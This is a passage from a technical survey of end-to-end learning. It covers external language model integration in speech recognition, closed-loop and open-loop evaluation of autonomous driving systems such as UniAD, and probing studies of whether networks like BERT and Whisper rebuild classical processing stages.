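Shallow fusion still chooses *night*. Giving the external model a weight of 3 would change that, but could also make the system override clear sounds elsewhere. Internal model estimation gives *knight* 70%, which is correct because the sound does not favour either word. The density ratio method also chooses *knight*, but it subtracts a stronger preference for *night* than the recogniser had. It would still have chosen *knight*, at 64%, if the external model had given that word only 0.4.

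Measurements suggest that real internal models are weak. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text as, roughly, a number of equally likely options. Meng and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 99 for a transducer's internal model and 30 for a separate model trained on the same transcripts. In *An Empirical Study of Language Model Integration for Transducer based Speech Recognition*, Zheng, An and colleagues (2022) therefore subtracted a very simple model based only on pairs of neighbouring word pieces or characters. This approach usually did better than the density ratio method and about as well as internal model estimation.

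### How much the subtraction helps

Subtraction helps more when the recogniser handles an unfamiliar kind of speech. The table gives word error rates for recognisers with and without an external language model.

| Recogniser and test | No external model | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal model estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues: transducer, unfamiliar audiobooks | 8.97% | 7.53% | 6.74% | 6.36% |
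| Meng and colleagues: attention model, unfamiliar audiobooks | 8.61% | 5.33% | 5.09% | 4.87% |
| McDermott and colleagues: YouTube transducer on voice searches | 17.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% | not tested |
| The same, after training on 21,000 hours of voice searches | 7.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Zheng and colleagues: transducer, familiar audiobooks | 3.81% | 3.04% | 3.00% | 2.99% |

In the last row, nearly all the gain came from adding the external model. On familiar speech, tuning set the weight of the subtracted term to 0.125 or less, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that shallow fusion is good enough there.

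McDermott and colleagues also compared the benefit of text with that of recordings. Training the YouTube recogniser on 10 hours of transcribed voice searches reduced its error rate from 17.5% to 12.5%, and the density ratio method achieved the same reduction without any such recordings. Using both reduced the rate to 10.1%. The language model was trained on 21 million transcribed searches, which matched the test unusually well, so ordinary written text would probably have helped less.

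The best weights were well below the theoretical value of 1. For the transducer in the first row, they were 0.30 for the external model and 0.14 for the internal one. With shallow fusion, the best weight for the external model was 0.12, so subtracting the internal model's score let the engineers give the external model more influence. McDermott and colleagues call the need for such weights a clear weakness of their method.

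### Whether strong recognisers still benefit

Engineers now often run end-to-end recognisers without an external language model, which is simpler and faster. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, tested whether this lowers accuracy. On the harder LibriSpeech recordings, adding an external model reduced a modern CTC recogniser's error rate from 5.00% to 3.88%.

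The language model helped more when the recogniser had less context. When the recogniser could use only 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, its error rate was 40.83% alone and 18.05% with the language model. The recogniser can probably do more of the language modelling itself when it has longer stretches of sound.

The amount of extra text seems to matter too. LibriSpeech has 80 times as much language-modelling text as transcripts, while a Spanish collection in the same study has about 6 times as much. Among the better language models, halving the perplexity reduced errors by about 16% on LibriSpeech and 3% on the Spanish recordings. The collections differ in other ways, but Zeineldeen and colleagues consider the amount of text a likely reason for the difference.

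Perplexity measures the language model alone, so relying on it can also produce an objective mismatch. Zeineldeen and colleagues made one model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing the ranking of possible next pieces of text. This raised its perplexity from 34 to as much as 135, but after they retuned the weights, the error rate stayed between 3.7% and 3.9%. Choosing a language model by perplexity alone could therefore mean rejecting one that works about as well.

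A general-purpose large language model can be less effective as the external model than a smaller one trained on text that matches the task. On one LibriSpeech set, the recogniser had an error rate of 5.02% alone and 3.75% with a 422-million-parameter model trained on LibriSpeech text. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 reduced the rate only to 4.29% without further training, but to 3.65% after training on LibriSpeech text with the recogniser's vocabulary.

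External models can help even when the recogniser itself contains a large language model. In *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Futami and Kawahara (2026) trained such a recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on company earnings calls. Its error rate was 11.2% alone, 9.1% with shallow fusion and 9.0% with the density ratio method. The density ratio method added two more language models, which made recognition take about 40% longer. Futami and Kawahara also added the changes learned from earnings-call text directly to the recogniser's weights. This required no extra computation during recognition, but lowered the error rate only to 10.6%.

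### A large language model inside or alongside

Many recent recognisers feed a speech encoder's output directly into a large language model, as speech language models for translation do. This design is closer to end-to-end training because the transcript loss can adjust both parts. *LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with shallow fusion, using the same Qwen2 language models and 25,000 hours of speech from the Loquacious collection for both.

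The fusion system combined a CTC recogniser trained on the speech with a language model adapted separately to the transcripts. The integrated system started with a trained encoder and a pretrained language model, which were then trained together. Joint CTC decoding, also tested, added scores from a CTC output on the encoder to those of the integrated model. The table gives word error rates on the Loquacious test set, with the language model using Qwen2's own vocabulary.

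| Parameters in the language model | Integrated | Integrated, joint CTC decoding | Shallow fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.88% | 6.14% | 5.84% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.62% | 6.06% | 5.78% |
| 7 billion | 6.13% | 6.05% | 5.73% |

Fusion did best at every size. Joint CTC decoding narrowed the gap, partly because the integrated model sometimes repeated phrases or left words out. With joint decoding and a smaller vocabulary designed for speech recognition, the 1.5-billion-parameter integrated model tied with fusion at 5.80%.

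An attention model trained only on the speech and its transcripts had an error rate of 5.93% with joint CTC decoding. The largest integrated model was therefore no better than a much smaller recogniser without a pretrained language model, and even fusion with the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

The ranking changed on a public leaderboard with eight test sets that were more varied, where Schmitt and colleagues compared only the 0.5-billion-parameter versions. The integrated model with joint decoding had an average error rate of 10.29%, compared with 11.06% for fusion. Fusion was better on both LibriSpeech tests, on recordings from the European Parliament and on TED talks. The integrated model was better on the other four sets, none of which resembled its training data.

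One set of accented earnings calls accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in the averages. On that set, fusion had an error rate of 34.2% and the integrated model 30.0%. Schmitt and colleagues do not know why the order changed. They used plain shallow fusion, so their comparison does not show whether subtracting an internal language model would have helped on unfamiliar speech. Two other leaderboard systems, trained on far more speech, averaged 5.63% and 6.42%. The gap between these systems and the two designs is much larger than the gap between the designs themselves.

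In *Bridging the Gap*, Mei, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that a system with an added large language model did not beat a well-trained end-to-end recogniser. They used 1,500 hours of conversation in 11 languages to adapt Whisper, a recogniser already trained on about five million hours of speech. They also connected adapted speech encoders, including Whisper's, to a 7-billion-parameter language model. On the main test, the error rate was 10.07% for adapted Whisper and 10.69% for the combined system. On recordings from another source, the error rates were 13.11% and 15.26%. Whisper without adaptation had an error rate of only 9.86% on those recordings, so training on a narrower set of data had made it worse on speech from outside that set.

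### Phonemes or learned vectors as the interface

Most systems that feed speech to a large language model use a projector, a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared this with passing written phonemes, an interface revived from the classical recogniser.

Trained on 960 hours of English, the best phoneme version had error rates of 2.78% and 6.75% on the two LibriSpeech tests. A projector attached to the same phoneme-trained encoder had error rates of 2.85% and 6.79%, which rose to 3.08% and 7.66% when the encoder had not been trained on phonemes. Most of the benefit therefore came from using phoneme labels as intermediate supervision, and it remained when the system passed vectors instead of phonemes.

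The details of the phoneme interface also affected the results. An earlier version left out the boundaries between words and did worse than a projector using the same encoder. The best version passed on eight scored phoneme sequences for each recording. When it passed on only the most likely sequence, its error rates rose to 2.94% and 7.19%. Keeping several candidates had also helped in the cheque reader.

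For Tatar, with only 20 hours of transcribed speech, the difference was much larger. The phoneme interface had an error rate of 17.44% and the projector 33.58%. Both systems used the same fixed encoder, which had already been trained to recognise phonemes in ten languages, including Tatar, and this probably favoured the phoneme interface. A projector also has to learn from transcribed recordings how speech vectors relate to the language model's vectors, and 20 hours is little data for that. The phoneme design needs less transcribed speech, but it depends on a pronunciation dictionary or a tool that predicts pronunciations from spelling, which end-to-end recognisers had made unnecessary.

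## Autonomous driving

A driving system's output changes its next input, unlike the output of a recognition or translation system. A car that steers too far left has to continue from there, whereas a speech recogniser that gets a word wrong still receives the rest of the same recording. This affects how engineers train driving systems and, even more, how they can compare them.

### From ALVINN to the modern stack

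End-to-end learning for driving begins with ALVINN in 1989. According to Kapse, its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 and one unit that tracked road brightness, and it had 29 hidden units and 46 output units. That makes about 37,000 connections. The outputs ranged from a sharp left to a sharp right turn.

NVIDIA's 2016 network had about 250,000 parameters and learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. Good drivers rarely drift, so the recordings contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. NVIDIA's engineers therefore added cameras to the left and right of centre and labelled their images with the steering that would bring the car back on course. They reported 98% autonomy on a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. Their measure counted each human takeover as six seconds of lost autonomy, so 98% corresponds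 to about one takeover every five minutes.

Steering from images alone also fails at junctions, where the correct action for the same view can be a left turn, a right turn or neither. Guan, Liu and colleagues write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that later networks solved this by taking a route command as an extra input.

Most companies instead built a pipeline of engineered stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Sensors and a detailed map establish where the car is. Perception finds other road users and the drivable area, and prediction forecasts where those users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking. Planners in these pipelines commonly used hand-written rules, which *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues,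 2023) calls ineffective for handling the vast number of situations that occur on the road.

### What a box leaves out

The usual interface between perception and prediction is a list of boxes. Each box has seven numbers for its position, size and heading, plus a label such as "car" and a confidence score from the detector. For a vehicle that fills 200 by 100 pixels of a colour image, these nine values replace 60,000 pixel values.

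When a detector reduces a scene to boxes, most of the values it discards are useless, but some would matter to a human driver. A cyclist who looks over one shoulder may be about to turn. A parked car with someone at the wheel and its front tyres angled outwards may be about to pull out. Their boxes look the same as those of harmless cyclists and parked cars. Engineers can add fields for brake lights or gaze, but they have to think of each one in advance and collect labels for it.

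Jointly trained systems usually pass learned vectors instead of bounding boxes. The vectors can carry details that a box leaves out, if those details help the final plan. A box has the advantage that an engineer can check it against the image and write a rule that uses it.

### UniAD, stage by stage

UniAD, the system in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, keeps the traditional stages but connects them with queries, learned vectors that each stand for one thing in the scene. It works in six steps:

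1. An image network combines the pictures from several cameras into a grid of features seen from above.
2. TrackFormer finds road users and follows them from frame to frame, with one query for each.
3. MapFormer produces queries for lanes, dividers and crossings.
4. MotionFormer uses both sets of queries to forecast several possible paths for each road user. It treats UniAD's own car as one of them.
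5. OccFormer predicts which squares of the grid will be occupied at each future moment.
6. The planner combines the car's own query with a command (left, right or straight on) and produces a path. A hand-written optimiser then shifts the path away from squares that OccFormer expects to be occupied.

The researchers first trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then trained everything together for another 20, because training in two phases was more stable. Each stage had its own labels. Joint training does not include the optimiser in the last step, which runs only when the system is in use.

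They tested the design by leaving out tasks. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took, and the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

| Version | Distance from human path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks, in separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planning | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
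| All five tasks, connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The version with separate branches also had the extra tasks, but it did worse than the version with planning alone. Labels for intermediate steps therefore helped only when later stages could use the results. Much of the final drop in collisions came when OccFormer was added, though some of that was probably due to the optimiser. In another test, adding the optimiser cut the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% but increased the path's distance from the human one from 1.07 to 1.15 metres.

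None of these versions trained the same stages separately, so the table does not show how much joint training contributed. In a more direct comparison on a later system, *UniTeD* (2026) reports that training perception and planning together scored 2.8 points higher than keeping them separate on NAVSIM, a planning test with a maximum score of 100.

### Scoring plans against recorded drives

The UniAD figures come from open-loop evaluation, in which the system never drives the path it plans. Researchers give it part of a recorded drive and compare its plan for the next three seconds with what the human driver did.

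Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed that a system may do well on such a test without perceiving its surroundings. They trained a small network on the car's past path, speed and similar measurements, with no camera images or laser data. On nuScenes, the collection of recorded city drives used to test UniAD, the network planned about as well as systems with full perception, and its average distance error was about 20% lower.

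The past path came from a human driver, so it might have revealed the path the network had to predict. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed it, leaving only the car's current motion and a driving command as inputs. They compared this network with versions of UniAD and of VAD, a similar system, and added a measure of how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road.

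| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Network with motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, with cameras and motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, with cameras and motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, without motion data | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

On the two usual measures, the network without cameras matched the systems that had them. One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where current speed and direction predict the car's path over the next three seconds well. On the added measure, however, UniAD left the road about half as often as the network without cameras.

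Li and colleagues also tested whether VAD used its camera images. Simulated rain reduced the accuracy of its map from 47.0 to 13.0, but the distance error of its plans rose only from 0.37 to 0.45 metres and the collision rate fell slightly. Blank images disabled perception completely but left the plans largely unchanged. Setting the car's speed input to 100 metres per second produced wildly impractical paths.

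These results weaken the evidence from UniAD's ablations, which use the same recordings and measures. Because a planner can score well on these measures without perception, they are a poor test of whether joint training makes perception more useful for planning.

Motion data can help or hurt a planner, depending on how it is trained. *DriveMLP* (2026) compared planners with and without motion data in simulated driving. Motion data lowered the score of a network trained to imitate recordings from 54.9 to 53.6, and that of a larger imitator from 61.3 to 54.8. When the first network learned by driving in simulation instead, motion data raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4. This is probably because imitation rewards a network for continuing its previous motion, whereas a network that learns by driving experiences the results of its own decisions and gains nothing from repeating a mistake.

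### What happens when the system drives

In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives in a simulator and has to continue from wherever its last decision took it. A simple calculation shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose a system makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and can't recover from its first one. An open-loop test of 1,000 steps finds one mistake on average, because each step starts from the human's position. If the system drives itself, the expected number of steps spent off course is

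$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right) \approx 368$$

Zhai and colleagues' network fails badly in such conditions, succeeding on only 1% of its drives in the simulator of *DriveE2E* (2025). It also had the largest open-loop distance error of the systems tested there, and *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop tests are still somewhat useful when the scenes are hard and varied enough.

Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test, has 220 simulated routes, each built around a difficult situation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring ...* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a replacement planner called CLAP-AD. CLAP-AD learns the path by imitation, then scores a range of speeds separately for collisions, red lights and stop signs. TFv6 in the table is a recent system that uses cameras and laser scanning.

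| System | Driving score, own planner | Driving score, CLAP-AD | Routes passed, own planner | Routes passed, CLAP-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 74.3 | 16.4% | 49.1% |
| VAD | 42.4 | 75.0 | 15.0% | 47.3% |
| TFv6 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 82.1% | 75.0% |

UniAD and VAD improved greatly when their planners got more structure. CLAP-AD blocks the gradient from the speed scores to the path, so that learning about speed cannot disturb the steering. But TFv6 did best with its own planner, perhaps because its training examples were more consistent. They came from a rule-based driver that used only what was visible to TFv6's cameras, whereas UniAD and VAD learned from a less predictable driver trained by reinforcement learning. The gap between UniAD and TFv6 therefore reflects training data and sensors as well as architecture.

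Simulator scores can also mislead. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues found in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes ignores the planned path and steers towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, removing this behaviour cut UniAD's score from 53.4 to 19.8 but left VAD's at about 52. A program that ignored every sensor, kept a constant speed and steered towards the route points scored 48.6 with the standard controller. Ten routes is a small sample, but the size of UniAD's drop suggests that much of its score came from the controller steering towards the route points.

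NAVSIM lies between the two kinds of test. It simulates a driving system's four-second plan in a recorded scene and scores it on collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road, but the system cannot revise its plan and other vehicles do not react. *DriveZero* (2026) reports overall scores of 83.4 for UniAD, 94.8 for human drivers and 95.3 for its own best camera-based system. That system scored higher than the human drivers for progress (92.5 against 87.5) but lower for avoiding collisions (99.2 against 100), so its higher overall score does not mean that it drove more safely.

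High NAVSIM scores are also weak evidence of how well a system handles longer drives. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several systems on 433 scenes in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds recorded streets so that a car can leave the original path. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from the route.

| System | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim score (maximum 1) | Scenes scored zero |
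|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |

UniAD scored 0.119, with zero in 349 of the 433 scenes. Only the last two systems in the table had trained in AlpaSim, so part of the gap comes from the other systems' unfamiliarity with its images. Gao and colleagues also used these scenes to develop Lao Siji, but it came third in AlpaSim's public challenge, where the final test scenes were hidden.

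The kinds of failure fit the calculation about compounding mistakes. In every system that had not trained in closed loop, leaving the road or the route was at least 2.5 times as common as hitting a vehicle in front. Gao and colleagues let their system drive, recorded where it drifted, and trained it on paths back to the correct line. Five rounds of this raised the score from 0.766 to about 0.91. Leaving these recovery paths out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117.

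### What companies mean by "end-to-end"

Driving companies publish less detail about their systems than researchers do, and they change those systems often. In 2023, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* grouped Tesla, Mobileye and NVIDIA together as users of a shared network with a separate branch for each task, but the three companies now describe their systems differently from one another.

Tesla comes closest to the narrow meaning of end-to-end learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez, whose account is favourable to the company, say that in 2024 version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) replaced the whole stack, from camera input to control of the car, with one neural network. Tesla has said that the network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space.

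In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and laser sensors, described a design between end-to-end and modular. The parts of its driving model pass learned vectors to one another, and gradients can flow through all of them during training. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo uses to check its driving. EMMA, a Waymo research model, is closer to pure end-to-end learning and writes a planned path as text directly from camera images and a route instruction.

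Wayve, a British company, describes a single learned driver that does not depend on detailed maps and can transfer between vehicles with different sensors. In its published research, the company has also trained image features on depth, motion and object categories.

Mobileye argues against relying on one network. It combines specialised networks with engineered algorithms in what it calls a compound AI system. It has also developed separate camera and radar–laser subsystems to back each other up, in line with its founders' argument that separate parts should rarely fail at the same time.

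NVIDIA sells both a driving system and tools to other companies. Its Alpamayo-R1 model writes out its reasoning and then produces a path. NVIDIA says the system it developed with Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end model alongside a separate classical stack that acts as a safeguard.

The three questions from the opening section separate these designs better than the label does:

| Company | Distinct parts? | Trained together? | Labels on intermediate steps? |
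|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network, by its own account | Yes | Extra outputs exist; their role in training is unclear |
| Waymo | Yes | Gradients can pass through all the learned parts | Yes, for objects and roads |
| Wayve | One learned driver | Yes | In some published research |
| Mobileye | Yes | Not as a whole | Yes |
| NVIDIA | A model and a separate safeguard | The model, but not the safeguard | Yes, for written reasoning |

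Guan and colleagues add a useful distinction for the last column. Some systems use intermediate outputs only in training, while others also produce them during driving, so a safety monitor can check them. Both kinds may be called end-to-end.

The term "end-to-end" is sometimes used loosely. Gao and colleagues call Lao Siji an end-to-end policy, but they trained only 5% of its parameters and did not retrain the image network, which came from openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system. Hand-written rules control the speed.

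### Crash records and investigations

Waymo has the most detailed public record of driving without a person at the wheel. Its researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million such miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Tesla said in November 2025 that cars using its supervised system in North America had travelled about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of about 700,000.

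Neither figure measures the effect of architecture. Waymo's cars have more kinds of sensor, use detailed maps and stay within approved areas. Tesla's supervised system relies on cameras and works on far more roads, but a driver must watch and take over when necessary. When Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the passenger seat.

Human supervision by itself makes it impossible to calculate the software's own crash rate from the total number of crashes. If the software would have a major collision every 50,000 miles without supervision, and its supervisors prevent 99% of them, the recorded rate will be one per 5 million miles. Software that is ten times safer would have the same recorded rate if its supervisors prevented only 90%.

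Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the calculation used earlier for rare failures, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has investigated both Tesla and Waymo. In October 2025 it began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. That month it also opened an investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles in December. It opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

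These cases show that cars of either design can break basic traffic rules, but not which design does so more often, because the fleets differ in size, distance driven and reporting. The cause of a violation is also unclear from the outside, since a car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly and planned badly.

A fair comparison would put a system trained as a whole and one whose modules were trained separately in the same cars, with the same sensors, maps, roads and supervision. Until someone publishes such a trial, simulations that change one part at a time are better evidence about architecture, despite their faults.

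### The best case for each approach

Supporters of learned driving can argue that hand-written planners do much worse in hard scenes even with perfect perception. In nuPlan, a simulator that gives planners the true positions of other road users, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92.8 on a standard set of scenes and 65.1 on a hard set. DriveRL, the learned planner used to teach DriveZero, scored 95.2 and 90.0. Better detectors would not have closed the gap between the two planners, because PDM-Closed already had perfect information.

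That is a strong argument for learning to plan, but a weaker one for training everything together. DriveRL receives a structured description of the scene, so it could serve as one stage of a pipeline. DriveZero's camera network then learned from DriveRL's example paths, and most of its image network stayed fixed. UniTeD's gain of 2.8 points is more direct evidence for joint training, though it came on a test that does not let the system revise its plan.

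The best evidence for explicit stages comes from speed control in Lao Siji. The system's network estimates the position and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a hand-written rule uses that estimate to limit the car's speed. When Gao and colleagues removed the rule, the number of scenes in which the car hit a vehicle in front rose from 15 to 76. None of their changes to the final training had a comparable effect on those collisions, although they never tried to teach the network to brake. They couldn't apply the rule to py123d_garage because that system doesn't estimate the position and speed of the vehicle ahead. Without the rule, the two systems scored about the same.

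## Whether end-to-end networks rebuild the stages they replaced

A driving network that has no output for the speed of the vehicle ahead may still compute that speed while turning the camera image into a planned path. If it does, engineers could try to read the speed from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs.

The claim that a network has "rebuilt" a stage can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

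| Claim | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The stage's output is readable from the activations | Train a probe | The probe may do the stage's work itself |
| The stages appear in their old order | Compare layers | Easy examples and spread-out information distort the order |
| The network uses the stage's output | Change the activations and observe the result | The change may simply break the network |

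A network can encode a quantity without using it to make a decision. Suppose a driving network encodes the speed of the vehicle ahead in one unit but uses the vehicle's size in the image to determine when to brake. A probe would read the speed correctly, but if the car failed to brake, that reading would not explain why.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) used probes to look for phones, the individual sounds of speech, in DeepSpeech2. DeepSpeech2 is a CTC recogniser that learns to transcribe recordings into letters without any phonetic labels.

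Belinkov and Glass trained a separate probe on each layer to identify phones, using recordings in which every phone had a marked start and end. Always guessing the most common phone would be right 7.25% of the time. Among the seven recurrent layers, accuracy peaked at 33.67% in the fifth and then fell. They suggest that the top layers deal more with relations between letters, such as the silent "g" in "bought", and keep less detail about individual sounds. A smaller version of the recogniser got more words wrong than the larger one (15% against 12%), but the probe on its best recurrent layer identified phones more accurately, at 37.77%.

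The probe also did fairly well on the spectrogram, the picture of sound frequencies that the network receives as input. The data-processing inequality implies that no later layer can contain more information about the phones than this input. A layer can only make the information easier to extract, and a powerful probe may do much of the extraction itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always count as category 17. The activations cannot reflect this arbitrary scheme, so a probe can learn it only by memorising words. They defined

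$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language network, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task. A probe with a large hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's result is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has used relevant structure.

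*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because it always gives "love" the same label, though the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The best strategy for the control is therefore only to memorise each word's label, which makes the control an unnatural comparison for a task that depends on context.

Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when given only noise. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell speech from other sounds using activations in Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text. The probes were right every time from layer 10 to layer 28, although Whisper had transcribed the other sounds as words. The probes used activations from the end of the transcript,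 so they may have partly relied on the kind of text that Whisper invents.

### Whether the old order survives

Older language-processing pipelines usually found parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for this order in BERT, a network trained largely to fill in missing words. They gave a series of probes access to one more layer at a time. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the "expected layer" for a task is

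$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

In the 24-layer version, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

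The network did not always process individual sentences in this order. In a sports report about a player who "smoked toronto", the probes first labeled "toronto" as a city. In later layers they labeled it as the thing being smoked, and then as a team. A pipeline that had already passed the label "city" to its next stage could not have made this correction.

Niu, Lu and Penn argue in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) that the averages do not establish the order either. If a task improves equally at all 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5, although nothing special happens there. A task that improves equally at layers 1 and 24 and nowhere else also gets 12.5. A later expected layer can therefore mean that the information is more spread out rather than computed later. In Tenney and colleagues' results, the largest single improvement for every task came within the first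 four layers.

Niu and colleagues then used a different probe on ten tasks, with 20 random starting points. The rank correlation between a task's most important layer and its place in the supposed pipeline was 0.50. The correlation fell to 0.13 when they left out surface features such as sentence length, so the layers hardly separated grammar from meaning. A task's most important layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks.

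The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify and memorise there.

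Studies of other networks also cast doubt on a fixed order. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found that, for Dutch, information for a single task appears in several parts of the network. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with a different training task, tends to hold linguistic knowledge in deeper layers. The evidence that grammar and meaning can be read from these networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the networks compute them in the pipeline's order.

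### Speech language models compared with their own cascades

Speech language models allow a more direct comparison, because engineers can build a cascade around the same language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four of them with cascades in which Whisper transcribed the speech. For Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, the cascade used the speech model's own language model. Gemini's is not available separately, so its cascade used Qwen2.5.

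The hypothesis is that a speech model and its matched cascade will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, when a transcript contains everything the task needs. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two systems sort news into four equally common topics and agree on 95% of items, $\kappa = (0.95-0.25)/0.75 \approx 0.93$.

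| Task | Ultravox and its cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm in television dialogue | 0.55 | 0.05 |

For comparison, two cascades with the same language model but different sizes of Whisper had agreement scores of 0.93 to 0.98 on the tasks that need only words. Ultravox therefore behaved almost like another cascade on news topics, but less like one on opinions.

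On common-sense questions, Ultravox's agreement was 0.78 with a cascade that used the same language model and 0.65 with one that used a different model. Without the matched cascade, some of the difference between language models would have looked like an effect of processing audio instead of a transcript.

When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong topics would match 33% of the time, but exceeding that rate shows little, because many systems would confuse technology news with business news. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so most of them came from the shared language model and are weak evidence that Ultravox had rebuilt a recogniser. Shared mishearings are stronger evidence. For example, both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante" and so lost the clue that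 a question was about Canada.

Qwen2-Audio diverged more, but not because it made better use of tone of voice. It identified sarcasm correctly 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers. Of the four models, only Gemini (68.1%) clearly beat the stronger Qwen2.5 cascade (60.0%).

Differences that did not show up in clean recordings appeared when background voices were as loud as the speaker. The stronger cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on the tasks that require only the words, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on opinions and common-sense questions. On opinions, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind.

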